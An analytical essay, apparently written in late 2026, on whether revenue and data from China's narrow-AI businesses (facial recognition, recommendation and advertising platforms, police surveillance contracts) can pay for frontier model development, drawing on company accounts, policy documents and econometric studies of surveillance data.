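# Can China's domestic markets for narrow AI fund frontier model development?

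## The question, the companies and the accounting terms

Chinese companies sell a lot of AI built for single tasks. Police forces and city governments buy systems that recognise faces in camera footage. Shopping, video and games apps use software that ranks what each user sees and chooses the advertisements. Some Chinese companies also build large general models that compete with those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. If revenue from face recognition and advertising can cover that cost, Chinese labs depend less on outside investors and the state.

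The question has a financial part and a data part, which need different evidence. The financial part is whether selling narrow AI inside China leaves enough cash to develop frontier models, and whether the people who hold the cash want to spend it that way. Economists call paying for one activity with the profit from another a cross-subsidy. The data part is whether the face images, viewing histories and purchase records that these businesses collect help to build a general model. The answers can differ, since an advertising business could pay for a language model trained entirely on public web text, while a police contractor might hold a huge store of video but lack the money to train a model on it.

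The question is about domestic markets, so it matters where a company earns its money. ByteDance earns money in China from the video app Douyin and abroad from TikTok. A yuan from either buys the same number of chips, but only Douyin's income is evidence about China's home market.

### Where narrow AI ends

Narrow AI systems are built for one kind of task, such as recognising faces, ranking videos or targeting advertisements. This definition follows the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which contrasts narrow AI with general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks or be adapted to do so. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the best available at the time. DeepSeek-R1, for example, was a frontier model in early 2025 but is not one now.

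The first of two problems with the line between narrow and general AI is technical. Under the 2025 report's definition, a general model still counts as general after a company adapts it to a narrower set of tasks. So if a shopping platform replaces its old advertising software with a system built on its own language model, its advertising income moves from the narrow category to the general one, even though advertisers are buying the same thing as before.

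The other, more important problem is working out how much revenue comes from narrow AI. Douyin's ranking system is narrow AI on any definition, but nobody pays Douyin for ranking. Advertisers pay for the attention of users, who come for videos that other people made, and merchants pay to sell goods to those users. Revenue would fall without the ranking system, but company accounts do not show by how much. Counting all of a platform's revenue as income from narrow AI overstates that income, while counting only products sold as AI leaves out most of it. Platform profit is best read as an upper limit on what narrow AI contributes. Surveillance contracts have a milder version of the problem, since a city that buys face recognition often buys cameras, servers and installation in the same contract.

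### The companies

The four vision firms are SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and CloudWalk, China's best-known facial-recognition specialists. SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk dominated the world market for facial recognition in the early 2020s, according to a 2025 history of Chinese AI policy from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Camera makers, chiefly Hikvision and Dahua, sell the hardware and put recognition software into it. iFlytek, a speech-recognition company, also sells a narrow technology to public bodies and other customers.

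Platform companies earn mainly from consumer internet services: ByteDance from Douyin and the news app Jinri Toutiao, Tencent from games and the messaging app WeChat, Alibaba from the shopping site Taobao, and Baidu from search. They also develop their own general models, so a cross-subsidy can happen within one company's accounts.

The independent labs' main business is developing models. The best known are DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models), Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and MiniMax. In statements that the newsletter ChinaTalk collected in early 2025, the founders of all four described their goal as artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental work. None of these labs has a surveillance or shopping business to fund its models. In early 2025, DeepSeek's money came entirely from its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer. High-Flyer trades with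 machine-learning models, which are a kind of narrow AI, but not the kind people usually mean when they ask this question.

Labs sell access to their models through an API, an interface for sending paid requests to a model that someone else runs. Many also publish open weights, the model files containing the numbers that training produced. MERICS's *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* explains that the developer shares these numbers but not the training code or data. Anyone may then run the model, including a competitor who sells access to it.

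### From face recognition to general models

Both halves of the question go back to the national AI plan that the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in July 2017. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the council ranked China first in the world in voice and visual recognition and said that massive data, huge demand for applications and an open market together formed "China's unique advantage in AI development". It wanted the core AI industry to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020 (about $22 billion at the 2017 exchange rate) and 1 trillion yuan by 2030 (about $150 billion). The council also acknowledged weaknesses in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

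In December 2017 the industry ministry turned the plan into product targets for 2020. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) lists eight kinds of product, none of which is a general model: connected cars, service robots, drones, medical imaging, video image recognition, voice systems, translation and smart-home goods. Face recognition in busy, moving scenes was to detect more than 97% of faces and identify more than 90% correctly. Chinese speech recognition was to average 96% accuracy.

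The Carnegie Endowment cites figures showing that Chinese start-ups received 11% of the world's equity funding for AI companies in 2016 and 48% in 2017, when the American share was 38%. According to Carnegie, China's leaders at the time understood AI through particular applications, such as surveillance cameras, speech recognition and factory automation, so they assumed it was much like other technologies in which China had already competed well.

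OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 upset that view. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of "general artificial intelligence". Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, says this was the first time a Politburo meeting readout had promoted the idea, but warns that the Chinese term can mean either AGI or, more modestly, general-purpose AI. Beijing's city government followed with measures to subsidise and pool computing power for developers of large models. Its officials called the need for computing "urgent" and named a shortage of good training data as a second constraint.

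That complaint seems to conflict with the "massive data" of 2017, but both can be true, because a country can have many labelled faces and still lack good text. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, says large datasets did give Chinese firms an advantage in computer vision and biometric recognition, but not in every field, and that developers have had persistent trouble with both the quality and the supply of training data.

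Analysts disagree about how far policy has moved. ChinaTalk presented the question as a debate between a believer and a sceptic, and sided with the sceptic because official statements repeatedly focused on uses in industry. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (October 2025) takes the opposite view. It argues that the party's phrase "new generation AI" had covered general intelligence since 2017, and that Xi Jinping gave equal weight to frontier breakthroughs and wide deployment when he addressed the Politburo in April 2025. However, the official headline on that meeting said Xi had called for AI "strongly oriented toward applications", as translated in *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

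Later documents offer some support to both sides. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 calls for "exploring pathways towards AGI development", but also for general and industry-specific models in parallel. The newsletter issue *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) takes the brevity of the AGI passage as a sign that near-term applications still come first. In Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) on December 1, an official of the state planning agency similarly emphasised applications, promising more projects to use AI in mines and emergency work. The sceptic still seems to have the stronger case, at least on emphasis, because most of the detail concerns putting AI to use, even though general models are now an official aim.

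This offers little reassurance to a lab that needs money. The Carnegie Endowment points out that mobile payments and e-commerce brought in clear revenue during China's internet boom, whereas many AI applications struggle to make a profit. It also reports that venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half year on year in the first quarter of 2025, just after DeepSeek's success.

### The gap in December 2026

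Chinese labs have still come close to the frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in days, by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The leading model on December 3, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

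"About three months" is therefore a fair summary, though the gap could be somewhat shorter or longer. Part of the 93 days is time that has passed since the model came out. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and customers had been able to use the model through the API since October 23, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Other measures give a wider gap. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag of open-weight models since January 2026 at four months on its own index. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong before Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Raschka adds that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. That applies to both American and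 Chinese labs, and MERICS noted in 2025 that many Chinese companies publish slightly older models and keep their best ones closed.

Moonshot, an independent lab with no narrow AI business of its own, has produced the strongest open-weight model in the world, so a company can get near the frontier without owning such a business. A narrow AI business may still have funded Moonshot indirectly, since Alibaba is one of its investors.

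### Profit and cash

The answer to the financial half of the question depends on which line of a company's accounts one reads. In an invented example, a company called Lakeside Vision installs face-recognition gates for city governments and bills them 100 million yuan in one year. The example ignores interest and tax, and the dollar figures below use a rounded rate of 7 yuan to the dollar.

| Lakeside Vision, one year | Million yuan | Million dollars |
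|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 14.3 |
| Direct cost of the gates | −60 | −8.6 |
| Gross profit (gross margin 40%) | 40 | 5.7 |
| Research, sales and administration | −35 | −5.0 |
| Operating profit | 5 | 0.7 |
| Fair-value gain on an investment | 20 | 2.9 |
| Reported profit | 25 | 3.6 |
| Cash received from customers | 70 | 10.0 |
| Cash paid to suppliers and staff | −95 | −13.6 |
| Cash from operations | −25 | −3.6 |
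| Capital expenditure on servers | −10 | −1.4 |
| Free cash flow | −35 | −5.0 |

Revenue is the value of the work Lakeside has delivered, whether or not customers have paid for it. Equipment and installation cost 60 million yuan. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what the company sold, is therefore 40%. Research costs another 25 million yuan, and sales and administration cost 10 million. The remaining 5 million yuan is operating profit.

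Lakeside also owns a small stake in a robotics start-up. When new investors buy into the start-up at a higher price, Lakeside raises the estimated value of its stake by 20 million yuan and records the increase as profit. This is called a fair-value gain, and it brings in no cash. Some real companies include such gains in their published operating profit, so a reader has to subtract them before comparing companies.

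By the end of the year, however, the cities have paid only 70 million of the 100 million yuan that Lakeside billed. The other 30 million are trade receivables, money that customers owe for work already delivered and billed. Lakeside has paid its suppliers and staff the full 95 million. In the last week of December it also spent 10 million yuan on servers. This is capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets. For AI companies, these are mainly chips, servers and data centres. The purchase hardly affects this year's profit, because accountants spread the cost over the years in which the servers will be in use. Free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capex, is minus 35 million yuan.

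So Lakeside reports a profit of 25 million yuan in a year when its bank balance falls by 35 million. It has no money for a language model unless it borrows, sells shares or draws on savings. The unpaid 30 million may arrive next year, but if sales keep growing, Lakeside will by then be owed even more for newer sales. And if a city cannot pay, Lakeside must write off the debt and book a loss on a sale it had already counted as revenue.

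Annual recurring revenue (ARR), which the model labs often report, needs similar care. It is recent monthly revenue multiplied by twelve, so a lab that sold 2 million yuan of API access in December can announce an ARR of 24 million yuan ($3.4 million) even if it sold only 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in the whole year.

The money question is about internal funds, the cash a business has left for new projects after its running costs and the investment it needs to keep going. Free cash flow is the nearest published figure, but it can be too low because it is calculated after subtracting any money already spent on the new project. Suppose 15 million yuan of Lakeside's research budget went on a language model. Adding it back gives internal funds of minus 20 million yuan ($2.9 million), so Lakeside still cannot afford the model. The same correction can change the answer for a platform company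 that is buying AI chips on a large scale. Its free cash flow may be low because its old business is weak, or because it has already put the surplus into frontier models.

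## What frontier development costs and how narrow AI could pay for it

Published figures for the cost of frontier development range from $6 million to tens of billions of dollars a year, mostly because people count different things.

### What the bill includes

DeepSeek gave the smallest and best-known figure in late 2024, when it put the cost of training one model at under $6 million (about 40 million yuan at the rate of 6.7 yuan to the dollar that Zhipu used in its 2026 accounts). Ngai and Leung (2026), in *China isn’t trying to beat the U.S. at AI*, call this "pocket change" beside what OpenAI or Google spend. But the figure covers only the final training run, the long computation that produces the model a company releases. Before that run, researchers test designs, data and training methods, often on smaller models, and many of these experiments fail. The lab has to pay for the experiments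 too, as well as for its staff and the data centres they use.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of this went to final training runs. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and basic research. Epoch AI estimated the split by adding up what the final run of each released model would have cost at cloud prices and comparing the sum with press reports of OpenAI's total. This method is rough, but MiniMax and Zhipu disclosed their spending on research computing when they listed their shares, and final runs were a minority of it there too. At OpenAI's proportions, DeepSeek's $6 million run would imply about $60 million of research computing, excluding salaries. DeepSeek's proportions may be quite different, but its figure still leaves out most of what a lab does.

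Staff pay accounts for less than a quarter of research and development spending at MiniMax and Zhipu. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports that the company spent $296.9 million (2.0 billion yuan) on research and development in the first half of 2026. Its entire payroll, including sales staff and shares given as pay, was $68.9 million, so even if all 568 employees had been researchers, about 77% of the research budget would have gone on other things. MiniMax attributes the budget's growth mainly to cloud services for training. Zhipu's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports 2.13 billion yuan ($317 million) of research and development spending and 482 million yuan ($72 million) of pay, and the same calculation also gives 77%.

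Adding a data centre owner's capex to the rent it receives from an AI lab would count the same costs twice. The owner pays for the building and chips at the start, as capex, and the lab then covers those costs, along with electricity, through its rent, which appears in its running costs. Anthropic mostly rents. Its computing and infrastructure cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026), but its capex was only $482 million (Tully, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, 2026). The companies it rents from had bought the chips and other equipment, which make up about 80% of the cost of a data centre.

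Renting does not free a lab from long commitments either. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Anthropic also told investors that computing on short contracts "currently costs significantly more" than computing on multi-year ones. This suggests that a company with steady income from a profitable older business may pay less for the same computing, because it can sign long contracts or buy its own chips.

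### The bill for a year

MiniMax spent $253 million (1.7 billion yuan) on research and development in 2025, according to CnTechPost's *MiniMax reports 159% revenue surge in 1st post-IPO earnings* (2026). It spent about $426 million (2.9 billion yuan) in the twelve months to June 2026, calculated by taking the 2025 total, subtracting the first half of 2025 and adding the first half of 2026. Zhipu spends more, at $634 million (4.3 billion yuan) a year if its half-year figure is doubled.

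OpenAI spent $19.18 billion (about 129 billion yuan) on research and development in 2025, including $10.59 billion paid to Microsoft. These figures come from audited documents that Zitron saw, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*; TechCentral.ie (2026) reports about the same total from data that the Financial Times reviewed. OpenAI's research budget that year was 76 times MiniMax's, up from $7.81 billion in 2024. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, though that sum also covers the computing it uses to serve customers.

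A Chinese lab needs roughly 5 billion yuan ($750 million) a year to stay near the frontier, a figure rounded up from Zhipu's current spending. Matching OpenAI's research spending would take well over 100 billion yuan a year.

### Four routes for the money

Zhipu and MiniMax cannot yet pay for their research out of their own sales. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* found that Anthropic, MiniMax and Zhipu each spent two to three times their revenue, based on data mostly from 2025. Anthropic has since begun to bring in more cash than it spends, with free cash flow of about $3.45 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Tully. The two Chinese labs still make large losses. Narrow AI could cover a lab's shortfall in several ways.

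The most direct way to fund frontier models is for a platform company to spend its own profit. Managers move cash from advertising or games to the model team without having to persuade outside investors. Sacra, an investment research firm, says that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can cross-subsidise AI on a scale that specialist labs find hard to match. Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, says that DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot, unlike the platform companies, have no mature business to draw cash from.

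Such spending may also help the older business. Zhao (2026), in *China and the US Are Running Different AI Races*, argues that Baidu and ByteDance give their chatbots away because they expect to earn the money back from advertising, cloud services and business customers. If that works, it is hard to tell which business is subsidising the other. Even the platforms have limited funds, though. Tencent and Alibaba together put about 120 billion yuan ($18 billion) of capex into AI in a single quarter of 2026, and Huxiu reports growing pressure on the free cash flow of both. Alibaba then announced that it would sell new shares to raise HK$80 billion (about 69 billion yuan, or $10 billion) for AI.

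An owner can also fund a lab from a private fortune, as DeepSeek's owner did with profits from High-Flyer. An owner who controls both companies can wait years for a return, or do without one. But the fortune may not keep up with rising development costs, and by August 2026 DeepSeek was also raising money from outside investors.

A third possibility is that a profitable company buys a stake in an independent lab, as Alibaba did with Moonshot. This is less dependable than a yearly budget from a parent company, because the lab has to find another buyer for its shares when the cash runs out. If the lab rents servers from its investor, part of the money returns to the investor as cloud revenue. A stake is also weaker evidence that narrow AI pays for frontier models. The investor may have earned the money in another business, and others in the same funding round may have no narrow AI business.

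Finally, a company with a high share price can raise a lot of money by selling a small stake. The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* reports that Zhipu's market value briefly passed HK$1 trillion in June 2026 (about 860 billion yuan, or $128 billion). At that price, selling new shares worth 0.5% of the company would have paid for a year of research at its current pace. The stock then lost nearly half its value, so raising the same amount would have required selling nearly twice as large a stake. Investors were betting on Zhipu's general models, but a company that sells facial recognition could raise money the same way while investors believe in its future. Investors would then be paying for the research, and the facial recognition customers would contribute only by making the company more attractive to them.

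### A test with round numbers

For a company that pays out of its own business, the test is short:

internal funds = revenue × operating margin before frontier research − investment the existing business needs

The company can afford a frontier lab if the result is at least as large as the lab's yearly cost. "Before frontier research" means adding back spending on frontier models, as in the Lakeside example. Investment means spending on new equipment beyond the wear and tear already deducted from profit, plus any cash tied up in unpaid customer bills. The formula leaves out tax, so it slightly overstates what the company can afford.

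A hypothetical company with revenue of 30 billion yuan ($4.5 billion) and a margin of 20% earns 6 billion yuan from its operations. If it needs to invest 1 billion yuan ($150 million), it has 5 billion ($750 million) left, exactly enough for the smaller bill. If competition cuts its margin to 10% while revenue stays the same, it earns 3 billion yuan and has 2 billion left after investment, which covers only 40% of the bill.

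Rearranging the formula shows that a company needs revenue equal to the sum of the bill and the investment, divided by the margin. The middle column below assumes investment of 1 billion yuan whatever the company's size. The last column assumes investment of 3% of revenue, which is more realistic for a company that must keep installing equipment or waiting for customers to pay.

| Margin before frontier research | Revenue needed, investment fixed at 1 billion yuan | Revenue needed, investment at 3% of revenue |
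|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20 billion yuan ($3.0 billion) | 19 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) |
| 20% | 30 billion yuan ($4.5 billion) | 29 billion yuan ($4.4 billion) |
| 10% | 60 billion yuan ($9.0 billion) | 71 billion yuan ($10.7 billion) |
| 5% | 120 billion yuan ($17.9 billion) | 250 billion yuan ($37.3 billion) |

When the margin falls from 30% to 5%, the required revenue rises sixfold if investment is fixed and more than thirteenfold if it grows with sales. At a 3% margin, the company in the last column, whose investment grows with sales, could never fund frontier development, however much it sold. Matching OpenAI's 2025 research budget would take revenue of about 430 billion yuan ($64 billion) at a 30% margin and about 2.6 trillion yuan ($384 billion) at 5%, even with no investment needs.

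The bill also grows. MiniMax's research spending in the first half of 2026 was 139% higher than a year earlier. If the 5-billion-yuan bill rose at that rate, it would reach 12 billion after a year, and the company with a 20% margin would need revenue of 65 billion yuan ($9.7 billion) instead of 30 billion. A narrow AI business that grows by 10% or 20% a year can therefore cover the bill at first but soon fall short.

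### How large is the home market?

People who think narrow AI can fund frontier development usually cite the size of China's market. Zhao calls it "vast and stratified" and argues that its different regions and industries leave room for smaller companies alongside the giants. Ngai and Leung argue that the profit pool is small because Chinese companies are reluctant to pay for software and often build their own. Jun Xu, an investor they quote, argues that the market for AI depends on what office workers earn, which is much less in China than in America.

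Zhao's own figures support the objection. He cites an estimate that in 2024 China spent $61.8 billion (about 410 billion yuan) on software and the United States spent $368.5 billion, which he calculates as about $84 per worker in China and $2,284 in America. Comparing these figures with the table, a company selling software to businesses with a 10% margin and fixed investment would need about 15% of China's software spending to support one lab.

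Low software spending is a much weaker objection to platform companies such as ByteDance and Tencent than to the independent labs and the sellers of business systems, because the platform companies do not depend on selling software. A shopper who would never pay for a chatbot still sees advertisements and buys things, and merchants pay to reach that shopper.

### State customers and custom projects

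The state is a second possible source of funding, since it both buys narrow AI and helps pay for development. Zhao mentions a national investment fund with registered capital of 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion by his conversion) and local vouchers that cover up to 80% of a company's cloud computing costs. Guo and Xu (2026) are sceptical of China's prospects in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, but even they accept that the party-state can mobilise enormous resources and occasionally produce outstanding companies such as DeepSeek.

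They add, however, that government borrowing for AI and chips has worsened an already severe debt burden. Promised money can also be slow to arrive. Zhao cites CSET research that found Chinese state guidance funds had historically paid out only about half of what they had committed. Grants and vouchers may help a lab a great deal, but they are not income from narrow AI, so they don't show whether sales of face recognition can pay for a language model.

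State and corporate customers often want systems fitted to their own needs, so each sale may become a new project. Software is so profitable because extra copies cost almost nothing, and a supplier that must send engineers to every site loses that advantage. Zhipu has had this problem with general models. In its accounts for the first half of 2026, the gross margin on its agents for businesses had fallen from 65% to 36% in a year, which Zhipu attributes partly to the cost of meeting varied customer needs.

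Zhao sees a benefit in the same practice, because Chinese suppliers that sell a finished result, with installation and adjustment included, get their systems into daily use faster. Custom projects are also not always less profitable per yuan of sales. Zhipu's gross margin was 38% on systems installed on customers' own machines, against 25% on its cloud service. But revenue from the installed systems fell by a fifth while cloud revenue rose 28-fold. Custom work can be profitable for a supplier and still be too small to fund a frontier lab.

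### Cheaper training and weak demand

Frontier models may cost less to develop in China. The Swiss bank UBS estimates that leading Chinese models cost about a tenth as much to train as comparable foreign ones, according to TechNode, which attributes the difference to smaller models and designs that use only part of the model for each task. Ngai and Leung also cite cheap electricity, discounted land and AI engineers who earn about 402,000 yuan a year ($57,000 by their conversion).

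Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* questions whether copying other labs' methods saves so much. MiniMax and Zhipu still use far more computing for experiments than for final runs, so learning from published work has not spared them the high cost of experimenting. But total budgets are also lower in China, as the 76-fold gap between OpenAI's and MiniMax's shows.

That gap partly reflects smaller ambitions and partly a shortage of computing power that money alone cannot fix. TechNode names computing capacity as the main constraint on Chinese model companies, and Guo and Xu put China's share of the world's AI computing power at 15%, against 75% for the United States. A company that passes the test above may still be unable to buy the chips it needs.

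The remaining argument for narrow AI is that China adopts the technology quickly. Zhao reports that 67% of Chinese industrial firms use AI in production, compared with 34% of similar American firms. Guo and Xu doubt that such progress can pay for itself in an economy with weak demand, too much capacity and falling prices. They argue that AI services should bring in revenue for further development, but that China's leading models earn little because their makers offer them free or very cheaply.

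Sales have grown quickly since Guo and Xu wrote. Zhipu's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 954 million yuan ($142 million), five times that of a year earlier, and the company raised its prices over the same period. Yet its gross profit covered only 12% of its research costs. MiniMax's revenue nearly quadrupled, but 61% of it came from outside mainland China. Selling abroad is a sensible response to weak demand at home, and Ngai and Leung expect more Chinese companies to do it. Those sales help the labs, but they don't support the claim that China's domestic market can fund them.

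## Studies of whether data from narrow AI leads to better AI

In September 2018 Kai-Fu Lee, a Beijing-based venture capitalist and machine-learning expert, told a forum that if data were the oil of the AI age, China would be Saudi Arabia. Gao and Wu reported in *China Is to Data What Saudi Arabia Is to Oil* (2018) that Lee argued China's mobile payment, meal delivery and bike-sharing businesses produced dozens of times as much data as America's. He expected China to catch up with the United States in AI within five years.

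Lee drew the argument as a loop in slides that NYU (2020) published. More data makes a better product, which attracts more users and more revenue. The revenue pays for more scientists and machines, and the new users supply more data. Lee had a financial interest in the argument. His slides list five AI companies in his firm's portfolio, worth a combined $23 billion, including one in face recognition.

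The think tank MacroPolo replied in *Much Ado About Data* (2019) that "more data" can refer to quantity, depth, quality, diversity or access. China's lead was doubtful even in quantity, because WeChat had 1.1 billion users and Facebook had 2.3 billion. Chinese companies knew more about each user's offline life and had better access to footage from public cameras, but American records were more accurate and better organised, and covered a wider range of people. A system trained on a billion Chinese faces might do badly in Ethiopia or Norway.

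A further objection is that a country can have an enormous lead in one kind of data and gain nothing from it elsewhere. In CSET's *R&D Funding Will Help U.S. Retain AI Lead Over China*, Jason Matheny, then the centre's director, said that data is not "a general-purpose resource". *The Geopolitics of Data*, a summary of CSET's research on military AI, gives the example that traffic data from civilian cars would be no help in training a self-driving tank to cross a shelled field.

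### Police video and commercial software

Lee and his critics argued mostly from examples. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2022), Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman measured the effect in one industry, facial recognition. They reasoned that a company hired to analyse police video can train its software on that video, then use the data or the trained software in products for private customers, such as a system that follows shoppers around a store. One contract in their data, signed with a police department in Heilongjiang in August 2018, required a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.

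The study covers 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms, matched with about 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Of these contracts, 28,023 were between the firms and public security agencies, which include police departments, border control and some "smart city" offices. Such an agency gave 919 of the firms their first government contract.

Nobody outside these deals could see how much data the agencies handed over, so the economists estimated it from the number of surveillance cameras per person. A dense network films the same face many times, and face-recognition software needs those repeated images to learn. For each prefecture, an administrative area that is usually a city with its surrounding counties, they divided the number of high-resolution cameras that local government had bought by the population. They classed a contract as data-rich if the prefecture was above the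 median when it awarded the contract, and as data-poor if it was below.

The researchers measured output by counting the registrations that Chinese companies must file with the industry ministry for new programs and major upgrades. They labelled 13,000 registrations by hand and trained a neural network to sort the rest into software for government, software for commercial customers and software with no clear customer. The network identified the customer correctly 72% of the time in tests, so the count of commercial products contains a fair amount of error, although the researchers set the network to leave out doubtful cases.

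### The triple-differences method

Before winning any contracts, the firms that later won data-rich ones already produced more software than the firms that won data-poor ones. A simple comparison of the two groups would therefore mislead, so the study uses a method called triple differences, which the invented firms below illustrate.

| Invented firm | Commercial products at the start | Three years later | Increase |
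|---|---|---|---|
| Won a data-rich contract | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| Won a data-poor contract | 9 | 19 | 10 |
| Had no contract yet | 6 | 10 | 4 |

Subtracting each firm's starting count removes lasting differences between firms, such as size. This leaves increases of 12 for the firm with the data-rich contract, 10 for the firm with the data-poor contract and 4 for the firm without a contract. The whole industry was growing, so the first two firms would have added about 4 products anyway. Subtracting those leaves 8 and 6. Both firms also gained money, reputation and official contacts from working for the police. Subtracting 6 from 8 removes the effect of these shared benefits and leaves 2 products as the estimated effect of the additional data.

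In the table, industry growth would cancel out in the last step anyway. It matters in the real study because firms won their contracts in different years, when the industry was growing at different speeds. The study makes all the subtractions at once with a regression:

products = firm effect + period effect + β₂(T) + β₁(T) × Data + error

T is the number of half-years before or after a firm's first contract, and Data is 1 for a data-rich contract and 0 for a data-poor one. The firm effects control for differences between firms, and the period effects control for the growth of the industry. β₂(T) is the change after a data-poor contract (6 in the example), and β₁(T) is the extra change after a data-rich one (2 in the example).

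The real estimates are close to these. Three years after the contract, firms with data-rich contracts had released 1.9 more commercial products than firms with data-poor ones, an increase of about 20% on their earlier output. The margin of error runs from roughly 0.8 to 2.9. They had also released 2.9 more government products, so engineers' work for the police did not reduce commercial output. The gap was 1.0 product after one year and only 0.5 after eighteen months, so the three-year figure is more informative than the early ones.

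β₂ gets less attention but matters for the question of money. After a data-poor contract, commercial output rose by 5.8 products over three years. Adding the 1.9 gives 7.7 for a data-rich contract, so about three quarters of the increase also appeared in places with few cameras. That part may come from the contract payments, from reputation, or from the smaller amount of data that a data-poor contract still provides. It may also reflect firms that were about to grow anyway. The study was designed to isolate the last quarter.

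### Could something other than data explain it?

Firms that won data-rich contracts had not been increasing their output faster than other firms beforehand, which is evidence against the most obvious alternative explanation, that better firms win those contracts. The estimate also changed little when Beraja and colleagues allowed for firms developing differently depending on their age, funding and earlier software.

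The result also held after controlling for a contract's value, the wealth of the city and the type of work, any of which might have made data-rich contracts better for firms. To test whether police contracts help firms mainly by signalling government approval, the researchers looked only at subsidiaries whose parent company had already worked for the government, and still found an effect. To test whether political connections explained the result, they excluded contracts with Beijing and Shanghai, and then contracts in a firm's home province. Neither change made much difference.

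They also asked whether firms gained from the data itself or from practice in handling it. Firms with data-rich contracts produced more software for storing and transmitting data, which suggests some learning. But firms that were already strong in such software, and so best placed to benefit from the practice, did not account for the commercial gains.

Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2020) reported in a summary of an early draft of *Data-Intensive Innovation and the State* that data-rich contracts attracted more bidders and lower bids, even when they compared bids by the same firm. Firms apparently valued the data enough to give up some revenue for it, so a contract that provides more data may bring in less cash.

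In *Discussion of Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021)*, the economist Matilde Bombardini (2021) questioned a later draft's use of cameras per person. She gave a hypothetical example with 100,000 cameras in Harbin, which has 10.6 million people, and 50,000 in Daqing, which has 2.9 million. Daqing ranks higher on this measure, with about 17 cameras per thousand people against 9, although Harbin's cameras would film far more faces. The published version addresses this criticism fairly well, since using the total number of cameras gives the same result.

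Bombardini's other objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that prefectures that invest heavily in cameras may also be good at choosing promising firms. Neither the flat trend before the contract nor the controls can fully rule this out, because growth that has not started yet would not show up in a firm's past output. She also thought the effect was very large. Using the draft's smaller estimate, she calculated that the data was worth about as much to a firm as a 10% subsidy.

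The study is good evidence that police data helped firms make more facial-recognition products, but much weaker evidence about whether those firms made money. The researchers could not observe profits. Firms with more software had higher market values, but a firm can have a high valuation and still lose money, and the best-known of these firms made heavy losses. The number of registered products also doesn't measure technical ability, because a minor shop-monitoring program counts the same as a breakthrough, even in the stricter test, which excludes small updates.

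### "AI-tocracy"

In *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), three of the same economists and one colleague studied whether political repression speeds up innovation. They found that local governments bought more facial recognition after protests and other unrest, and that these purchases made later unrest less likely. They also studied firms that won police contracts in prefectures where unrest had been above the median in the previous quarter. Two years after such a contract, a firm had released about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About 5 of the 10 were commercial.

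Busy, fast-growing cities may have both more protests and more customers for software, so the researchers repeated the test with unrest predicted from the weather. Weather affects whether people protest but has no obvious effect on a software company based elsewhere. The results were similar. Winning firms were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms with contracts from other agencies in the same places.

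These estimates are weaker evidence about data than those of the earlier study. When Beraja and colleagues compared police contracts with other government contracts in the same places, the police contracts led to 5.5 more commercial products. After they controlled for the size of the firm and the value of the contract, this fell to 2.0, which was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. When they used the weather to predict unrest, the controlled estimate was 1.6 and clearly different from zero. They argue that controlling for contract value may be too strict, because the payment is one of the ways a contract helps a firm. That is reasonable, but it means much of the 5.5 may come from the money. Lee's loop would work whether the benefit came from money or data, but a claim that surveillance data has special value has to rest on the smaller, controlled estimates.

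The paper describes its subject as "frontier innovation", which could be confused with frontier models. In a footnote, the economists define this as new products in an advanced technology and say that these are generally small inventions. They also say they could not tell whether the extra facial-recognition work came at the expense of other kinds of AI. If police contracts drew engineers away from language research, the contracts could have slowed work on general models while speeding up face recognition.

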